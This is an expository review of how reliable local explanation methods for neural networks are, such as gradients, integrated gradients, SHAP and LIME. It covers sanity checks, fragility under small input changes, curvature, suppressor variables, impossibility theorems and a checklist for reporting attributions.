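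Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) proposed two revisions in *Sanity Checks Revisited*. One averages each explanation over noisy copies of the input before comparing explanations, so a method gains less from being noisy. The other randomises all the weights at once and measures whether the explanation becomes more complex, meaning that its scores are spread more evenly. This version doesn't need a similarity measure or an order for randomising the layers. But it assumes that a random network should have a more disordered explanation than a trained one, and the edge-like gradients of simple convolutional networks suggest this isn't always true.

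### Small changes to the input

A method can depend on every weight and still give very different explanations for two images that a person can't tell apart. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) searched for small changes to an image that moved the highlighted area but left the predicted category the same. They found such changes for the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

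Deliberately chosen changes may be very rare in practice, so the results with random noise are more informative. When every pixel was moved up or down at random by 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, the maps for the original and altered images shared on average less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels. This is still more than chance would produce, since two random selections from an image of that size would share about 2%. The measure is also strict, because two maps that highlight neighbouring pixels of the same eye may have no pixels in common.

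Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured instability as the largest change in an explanation $E$ relative to the change in the input, within a distance $\varepsilon$:

$$L(x) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon} \frac{\lVert E(x') - E(x)\rVert}{\lVert x' - x\rVert}$$

LIME and SHAP were less stable by this measure than methods based on gradients, partly because they rely on random samples. But the gradient itself jumps at a kink, such as the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ in $g$, however small the step, so $L$ has no upper limit there. Comparing $L$ between methods can also mislead, since doubling all the scores doubles $L$ without making the explanation less reliable.

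Unstable explanations are a different problem from the better-known one of adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to the input alters the prediction. Lee and colleagues point out that a gradient can be large and stable, in which case small changes to the input have big effects on the output but the explanation stays the same.

### Adding a constant to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, examined a change that shouldn't matter at all. They added a constant to every input and adjusted the biases of the first layer to compensate. For a first-layer unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$, a shift of $m$ gives

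$$w\cdot(x + m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

so all the activations, outputs and gradients stay the same. Gradient times input changes, however, because the input has changed. Suppose a digit classifier receives white strokes as 1 and a black background as 0. After a shift of −1, the strokes are 0 and the background is −1. All the scores then move from the strokes to the background, although the network makes the same predictions for the same pictures.

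The same shift can change integrated gradients scores, depending on the baseline. For $g$ at (0.3, 0.4) with a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are 0.3 and 0.4. Adding 1 to both inputs moves this point to (1.3, 1.4) in the adjusted network. The scores stay the same if the baseline also moves to (1, 1), but become 0.34 and 0.36 if it remains at (0, 0).

This is simply a change of reference value, and a contribution always depends on the reference. That suggests defining the reference by what it means (a black image, for example) instead of by the number zero. The experiment is a more serious criticism of gradient times input, which has no baseline to move because its reference is whatever input is coded as zero.

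### How curvature turns the gradient

*Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) explains instability geometrically. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map but with more dimensions. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to this surface, so its direction barely changes if the surface is nearly flat. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient a long way while leaving the output unchanged.

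The curvature $\kappa$ of a surface is the rate at which its perpendicular turns. For a circle of radius $R$ it is $1/R$. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to a length of 1, $d$ the distance between two inputs measured along the surface, and $\kappa_{\max}$ the largest curvature in that area. Then

$$\lVert n(x) - n(x')\rVert \le \kappa_{\max}\,d$$

The gradient's direction can therefore change quickly only where the curvature is high. (The bound doesn't apply where the gradient is zero, as on the flat parts of $g$, because a zero gradient has no direction.)

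In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. For example, the bias-free network from earlier, which computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$, outputs 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), which are 0.014 apart. But the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second, so it turns by 90 degrees. A deep network has a great many creases, and a high-dimensional input can cross them in many directions.

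### Smoothing the network or its explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues' main remedy is to replace each ReLU with a softplus, the rounded version that Janizek and colleagues used for interactions. The largest possible curvature is proportional to the constant $c$ in the softplus. In the example, the smoothed network is

$$x_1 + \frac1c\log\left(1 + e^{c(x_2 - x_1)}\right)$$

With $c = 10$, its gradients at the two points are (0.525, 0.475) and (0.475, 0.525), which differ by about 6 degrees instead of 90. These gradients are also better explanations, since a small change can switch which input is larger. At (1, 0), far from the crease, the gradient is still almost exactly (1, 0).

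One can make the replacement just for computing the explanation, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. But the explanation then describes a slightly different function. At (1, 1), the smoothed network gives 1.07 instead of 1, and such errors can add up over many layers. Averaging a ReLU over a certain bell-shaped noise distribution gives exactly a softplus, so for a single layer this method is a form of SmoothGrad that needs no samples.

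Another option is to train a network with less curvature. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2022) found that explanations became more stable with smoother units, a penalty on large weights, or a penalty on the second derivatives. A strong penalty limits which functions the network can learn, so it can reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues' digit network lost almost no accuracy with moderately larger linear pieces, and a percentage point with still larger ones. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022) report much lower curvature with about the same accuracy. The loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on the method and on how much stability one demands.

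Someone who has to keep the original network can at least check how far from the input its explanation holds. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, suggest that developers guarantee that an explanation is valid throughout a stated region around the input. Such guarantees would be particularly useful to outsiders, since a developer can design a model so that its explanations look harmless.

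### When the network itself is unstable

When an explanation is unstable, the fault may lie in the network, because a faithful explanation of an unstable network will also be unstable. In the example above, the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both correct, and a method that gave the same scores at both points would get at least one of them wrong.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's answer to this reply depends on what the explanation is for. Someone looking for weaknesses in a network may want to know about abrupt changes in its slopes, but a map that changes with invisible noise is of little use for learning which features of a photograph matter for a category.

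The size of the change to be explained also matters. For $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the exact derivative accurately predicts the effect of a tiny step, but the slope of the best-fitting line predicts the effect of a step of 0.1 far better. When two similar inputs have different explanations, one can check whether the network or the explanation is at fault by changing each input by an amount of practical interest and comparing the actual change in output with the predicted one. If the predictions are good, the network behaves differently at the two inputs. If they are poor, the explanations cover too small a neighbourhood for their purpose.

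Stability alone is not evidence that an explanation is faithful to the network. An edge detector doesn't use the network at all, yet it gives almost the same picture for two nearly identical images. Guided backpropagation does too, and its map for the panda stayed nearly the same even after the prediction had changed. A method chosen for its clean, stable maps could therefore be one that barely depends on the network's decision. The gradient does depend on the network, but it can change between nearly identical inputs.

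### Transformers and language models

Most of these experiments are from 2017 to 2022, and they usually tested convolutional networks. Some of the methods that failed have no equivalent in current language models. Guided backpropagation, for instance, is defined for ReLUs, and many language models use smooth gated units instead.

More recently, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduced HiT, a vision transformer whose category scores are built from the separate contributions of image patches. Randomising its layers step by step, from the deepest to the shallowest, had a reassuring result: the maps had little similarity to the originals. This would be expected when the map is part of the score's calculation, so the test provides little evidence about methods applied to ordinary transformers. Low similarity can also result from noise, as Binder and colleagues showed.

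Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested transformer-based text classifiers in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They compared the word scores of two models that differed only in their initial weights, and those of a trained model and one with random weights. The scores agreed less than expected for the first pair and more than expected for the second.

Near-identical inputs are harder to define for text, because any change to a word is visible. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep NLP*, replaced a few words with similar ones and kept only changes that did not alter the predicted category. Across three transformer models, changing fewer than 10% of the words on average lowered the agreement between the old and new explanations by over 20%, for both LIME and integrated gradients. Some change in the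 explanation is appropriate, since a new word can alter the meaning of its neighbours. The researchers also searched for replacements that would disrupt the explanations, so ordinary paraphrases would probably have less effect.

In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied randomisation to a newer kind of explanation in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and used an automated procedure to score how well a short description captured each feature. Features from random and trained models scored similarly. A random network still preserves much of the information about which words it received, so a feature can respond consistently to one word even though the network has learned nothing. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that a feature plays a role in what the model has learned.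 Researchers build some linear explanations of language models from these features, although the features themselves aren't linear maps.

Explanations can also differ between networks that make similar predictions. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained image models to predict people's authenticity ratings of 1,367 AI-generated pictures. The best models reached about 80% of the maximum accuracy possible given how consistent the ratings were. The researchers trained ten versions of each type of network and compared the explanation maps produced with GradCAM, LIME and a masking method. The maps usually agreed well between versions of the same type but only weakly between different types, even when those types predicted the ratings about equally well.

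All ten versions of a type shared the same pretrained layers and differed only in a small network on top, so the agreement within a type is less impressive than it sounds. Two networks can reach similar predictions from different cues, so maps from different types can disagree without any of them being wrong. But the disagreement makes the maps poor evidence about which cues people use, which is what Re Depaolini and Hasson wanted to find out.

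## What may be inferred from a local linear map

The case for explaining a network by a local linear map comes down to a short argument:

1. People can understand a linear model from its weights.
2. Near the input in question, the network equals a linear model, or nearly does.
3. So people can understand the network's decision on this input from those weights.

Each step holds only under certain conditions, and the conclusion also depends on what "understand" means. It could mean knowing how the output would respond to a changed input, or knowing which features carry evidence about the outcome that the model predicts. The same weights can be a correct answer to one of these questions and a misleading answer to the other.

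### Large weights on uninformative features

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, return to an example from 2014 in which the model is exactly linear. The outcome is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature $x_1$ is the outcome plus noise. The second feature $x_2$ is only noise, but it is correlated with the noise in the first. If the two noises have standard deviations of 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear classifier uses the sign of

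$$x_1 - 1.6\,x_2$$

The second feature is independent of the outcome, so a classifier that used it alone would be right half the time. It still has the larger weight, because $1.6\,x_2$ is the best available estimate of the noise in $x_1$. Subtracting it reduces the standard deviation of that noise from 1 to 0.6, which raises the accuracy from 84% to 95%.

A feature that improves predictions in this way without being predictive itself is called a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects for age. A doctor who saw a large weight on age might wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor.

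A more accurate method of explanation wouldn't help, because the explanation is already exact. Haufe and colleagues list the gradient, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that give suppressors nonzero scores. The usual tests of faithfulness don't reveal the problem either, because removing the suppressor $x_2$ lowers the model's accuracy, so a method that ranks it highly passes.

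In their other example, the first feature is $x_1 = y - x_2$, where $y$ is the outcome and $x_2$ is independent of it. The model $x_1 + x_2$ then recovers $y$ exactly. Suppose $y = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, so $x_1 = 1$. If someone changes only the model's input for $x_2$, from 2 to 5, the output rises from 3 to 6, as the weight of 1 predicts. But if the quantity that $x_2$ measures changes to 5, $x_1$ falls to −2 and the output stays at 3.

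The weights describe the function correctly, so a developer can rely on them to find out which inputs it responds to, but they don't show why it responds. In a hiring model, for instance, a large weight on an applicant's sex could mean that the model favours one sex, or that it removes the influence of sex from another feature. To find out which, the developer needs to know how the features are related in the data.

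Haufe and colleagues recommend the Pattern approach, which relates the model's output to each feature separately. In the first example, the output's covariance is 1.36 with $x_1$ and exactly 0 with $x_2$, so the suppressor gets a score of zero. Later versions extend the idea to nonlinear models and single inputs. However, a feature that the model ignores entirely would get a nonzero score if it were correlated with the output. Pattern scores therefore show which features carry information about the outcome, but the weights are still needed to describe the function.

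### No linear map fits every neighbourhood

A fitted line changes with the width of its neighbourhood, as the slopes of $g$ showed. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proves a more general "no free lunch" theorem. Let $d$ be the smallest worst-case error that any linear map can achieve over the whole input space. However well a linear explanation fits the network on one neighbourhood of $x$, its worst-case error on some other neighbourhood of $x$ is at least $d$.

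The proof uses the input at which the explanation's error is largest. That error is at least $d$, because no linear map has a worst-case error below $d$. The new neighbourhood is the straight line from $x$ to that input.

On the unit square, the linear map with the smallest worst-case error for $g$ is $0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and that error is 0.25. Every linear explanation of $g$ at (1, 1) is therefore off by at least 0.25 somewhere in the square.

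The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The bad neighbourhood may extend far from $x$, where no one expects a local explanation to hold, so the network can still be almost linear close to $x$. But the theorem rules out recommending any method as the best local approximation without specifying the neighbourhood.

### The same probabilities from different scores

With a classifier, it also matters which function one linearises. Simonyan and colleagues used the raw category scores $f_k$, which the softmax then turns into probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out in 2021 that the probabilities don't determine the gradients of these scores. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every score gives

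$$\frac{e^{f_k + h}}{\sum_j e^{f_j + h}} = \frac{e^h e^{f_k}}{e^h\sum_j e^{f_j}} = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}, \qquad\text{but}\qquad \nabla(f_k + h) = \nabla f_k + \nabla h.$$

Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a score of $2x_1$ and "dog" a score of 0. Adding $5x_2 - 2x_1$ to both changes them to $5x_2$ and $5x_2 - 2x_1$. Both versions give the same class probabilities for every input, but the gradient of the cat score is (2, 0) in the original and (0, 5) in the new version. A saliency map for the cat score would therefore highlight $x_1$ in the original and $x_2$ in the new version.

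The training loss for a classifier usually depends on its probabilities, so training does little to constrain $h$ directly. Good predictions are therefore no evidence against a misleading $h$, though trained networks may not have one. An easy remedy is to explain the difference between two scores, because $h$ cancels. The gradient of "cat" minus "dog" is (2, 0) in both versions. $h$ also cancels in Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez's measure, which is the score of "Madrid" minus that of "London".

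### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what an explanation lets us conclude about a model. It considers two practical questions. A person refused a loan may ask whether raising a feature would raise or lower the model's output. A hospital may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the output at all.

Their main theorem concerns attribution methods with two properties:

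- **Completeness:** as before, the scores add up to the output minus the baseline's output (or its average, if the baseline is a distribution of inputs).
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of values the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest within that range with a function of two linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size generally satisfy the second assumption.

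Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution alone which of two behaviours a model shows within the range. Let the specificity be the probability of recognising the first behaviour correctly and the sensitivity the probability of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin achieves a sum of 1, so the attribution gives no guarantee of doing better than guessing.

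Models with a single input show why. If the input is $x = 1$, the baseline is 0, and the question is about the range from 0.8 to 1.2, completeness allows only one score, $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Model | Output from 0.8 to 1.2 | Output at 0 | Score | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | $2 - x$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| C | $x$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Between 0 and 0.8, each model follows a straight line. Models A and B have the same score, although raising the input raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Models A and C behave identically in this range but have different scores. Bending a function outside the range can produce any score without changing the function inside it. The full proof uses models that depend on only one of many features, and linearity reduces them to this case.

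In these examples, all complete and linear methods give the same scores, so agreement between SHAP and integrated gradients wouldn't make either more trustworthy. The theorem doesn't show that disagreement among methods is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey interpret it that way.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that aren't complete, such as the plain gradient, which correctly distinguishes all three models' behaviour, and local versions of LIME and SmoothGrad. It also doesn't address how to divide the difference between the output and the baseline's output among the input features, which is what complete methods are designed to do. And it is a worst-case result, so attributions may still be informative about the networks that training produces in practice.

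Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient reliably detects whether a feature matters over a small enough range. As printed, their result uses one range for every model in the class, which can't be right for all differentiable functions. For any given range, some function is flat at $x$ but has a spike elsewhere in the range. So the range has to depend on how quickly the model's slopes can change.

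### Tests on simple curves and trained networks

Complete methods can also fail on average, even for very simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues consider curves of the form $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. For example, if $n = 2$ and the baseline distribution has mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the score is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. Their signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time.

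Bilodeau and colleagues tested explanation methods on trained networks, using five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. They found the true answers by varying one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images.

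The image test was harsh because it treated single pixels as features, while people usually look at whole regions of a map. But a gradient should be good at predicting the effect of a small change to one pixel. Its failure suggests that the slopes in these image networks often change within a tenth of a pixel's range, which fits with the tiny linear pieces that Lee and colleagues found.

### When an explanation adds information

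Günther and colleagues ask how far an explanation narrows down what the model could be. They start with all the functions that are possible given what the reader already knows, and keep those with the correct prediction at $x$. From these, they keep only the functions that would get the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step makes the set less complex. They measure a set's complexity by how well its best-fitting function matches random labels of +1 and −1, averaged over many draws of the labels.

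By this definition, an explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but uninformative. So is the matrix $yx^{T}/\lVert x\rVert^2$, which reproduces any function's output $y$ at a single input $x$.

For linear functions, the prediction and the gradient together determine the whole function, so the gradient is as informative as possible. For the class of all differentiable functions, the gradient isn't informative at all. Günther and colleagues prove that it is also uninformative for functions that stay close to a straight line but may have steep wiggles, such as $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. Limiting the slopes helps only if there is also a limit on how quickly the slopes change.

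Suppose, for example, that the output at $x$ is 1 and every slope is between −5 and 5, so the output at $x + 0.1$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Learning that the slope at $x$ is 2 hardly narrows this range, since the slope could change to 5 or −5 almost immediately. But if slopes also can't change by more than 4 per unit of distance, the output at $x + 0.1$ must lie between 1.18 and 1.22.

Explanations that use more of the input space aren't necessarily more informative. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and even for sums of such trees with one feature each, although it recovers each feature's contribution to such a sum. By contrast, an explanation that gives the closest input with a different decision is informative even for very large classes of models, because it guarantees the same decision at every shorter distance. Practical software usually finds a nearby input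 with a different decision, but doesn't guarantee that it is the closest.

The definition is easy to satisfy. In the calculation above, the gradient would still be informative if the limit were 4 million instead of 4, although the resulting bounds would be useless at any practical distance. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet measure how informative an explanation is. The negative results concern very large classes of functions, and a trained network may be much better behaved than the worst members of its class. But someone who receives an explanation needs a reason beyond the explanation itself to believe this.

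### Similar behaviour, different explanations

Even an informative explanation is about one network, while researchers often want to learn about the task or the world. *Signal or noise?* illustrates the difference in a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data from different random seeds were all accurate, but the correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52 on average, and 0.57 for the simple task of recognising a normal heart rhythm. The paper compares this result with the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same attributions, but two networks can be similarly accurate without computing the same function.

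A map also does not show which property of a region matters to the network's output. If it highlights the T-wave, one of the bumps in the trace of a heartbeat, the network might be using the wave's height, shape or timing.

Re Depaolini and Hasson found weak agreement between different types of network that predict how authentic an image looks. Ratings of authenticity overlap with ratings of image quality, and a comparison with separate quality ratings showed that networks of the VGG type relied mainly on quality. Their maps therefore provide little information about authenticity, and the maps themselves did not reveal this problem.

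Combining several types of network improved the predictions, and masking parts of an image produced a map for the combined model. This map avoids the need to choose between conflicting maps, but it explains the combined model and may still not show which cues people use.

### Narrower claims

Defenders of local explanations can accept most of these results and claim to answer only a narrower question. Haufe and colleagues point out that a regulator may want to know whether a protected attribute unduly affects decisions, a doctor may ask whether a model relies on biologically irrelevant features, and a developer may ask which features the model could do without. No current method answers all three questions. The gradient shows only how the model's output changes when its input changes slightly.

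An explanation can also score groups of features instead of single features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes this and presents proofs that single-feature scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. For $g$ at (1, 1), treating the two inputs as a group gives a clear answer, because setting both to zero lowers the output by 1.

Another option is to restrict the model, for instance by training it to have low curvature, so that the second step of the argument is true by design.

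For an existing network, one can report how far the explanation holds. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius and a limit on how quickly it changes within that radius, provided the model's slopes are bounded. For $g$ at (1, 1), one would report that the gradient is (0, 0) and stays constant up to a distance of 0.7. A reader could then conclude that changing the input by less than 0.7 does not affect the output, and would know not to apply the gradient to the input (0, 0), which is 1.41 away. For large networks, the guaranteed radius may be too small to be useful. Measuring the error over a stated neighbourhood is then more practical, although it guarantees less.

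The most direct way to find out how a change in the input affects the output is to make the change and run the network again. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input, and someone wants to know whether it changes by 0.01 anywhere as a feature rises by up to 0.05. If it does, it must differ from its present value over at least a fifth of that range, so a dozen random tests would detect the change with a probability of at least 93%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a similar probability. A local map can reduce this number by suggesting which changes to test first. Because the suggestions are then tested, it does little harm if some are wrong.

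These tests establish what the network does with an edited input, but not what would happen if the corresponding quantity changed in the world, as the example with $y - x_2$ shows.

### A reporting checklist

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed ten items that a study should report whenever it uses attributions. The table applies their list to the integrated gradients of $g$ at (1, 1), where each input has a score of 0.5.

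| | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, input and the output to explain | $g$, at (1, 1), with its only output |
| 2 | Features and any processing for display | The two inputs, with signed scores |
| 3 | Baseline | (0, 0) |
| 4 | What a feature's absence means | The feature takes its baseline value |
| 5 | Path or sampling method | A straight line with 100 points |
| 6 | Axioms that the method does and doesn't satisfy | Satisfies completeness and linearity, among others |
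| 7 | Approximation error and randomness | The scores add up to 1, with no random steps |
| 8 | Sanity checks | Negating the output weights negates both scores (a partial check) |
| 9 | Faithfulness and stability | Resetting one input should change the output by −0.5, but the change is 0. At (1, 0.9), the scores are 0.53 and 0.47. |
| 10 | Known failure modes | With the baseline (1, 0), both scores are 0 |

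The first seven items allow someone else to reproduce the scores. The ninth is the most useful for deciding what to conclude from the scores, because it compares them with what the network does.

Sarpong and Commey group the first three items under specifying the question, but these items cover the model, the features and the baseline, not the purpose. A study could therefore complete the list without stating what its readers should be able to conclude. Bilodeau et al. and Haufe et al. would both start with the purpose, because the choice of method depends on it. For example, a loan applicant asking about a small change needs a slope, while one asking about a large change needs the network's output after that change.
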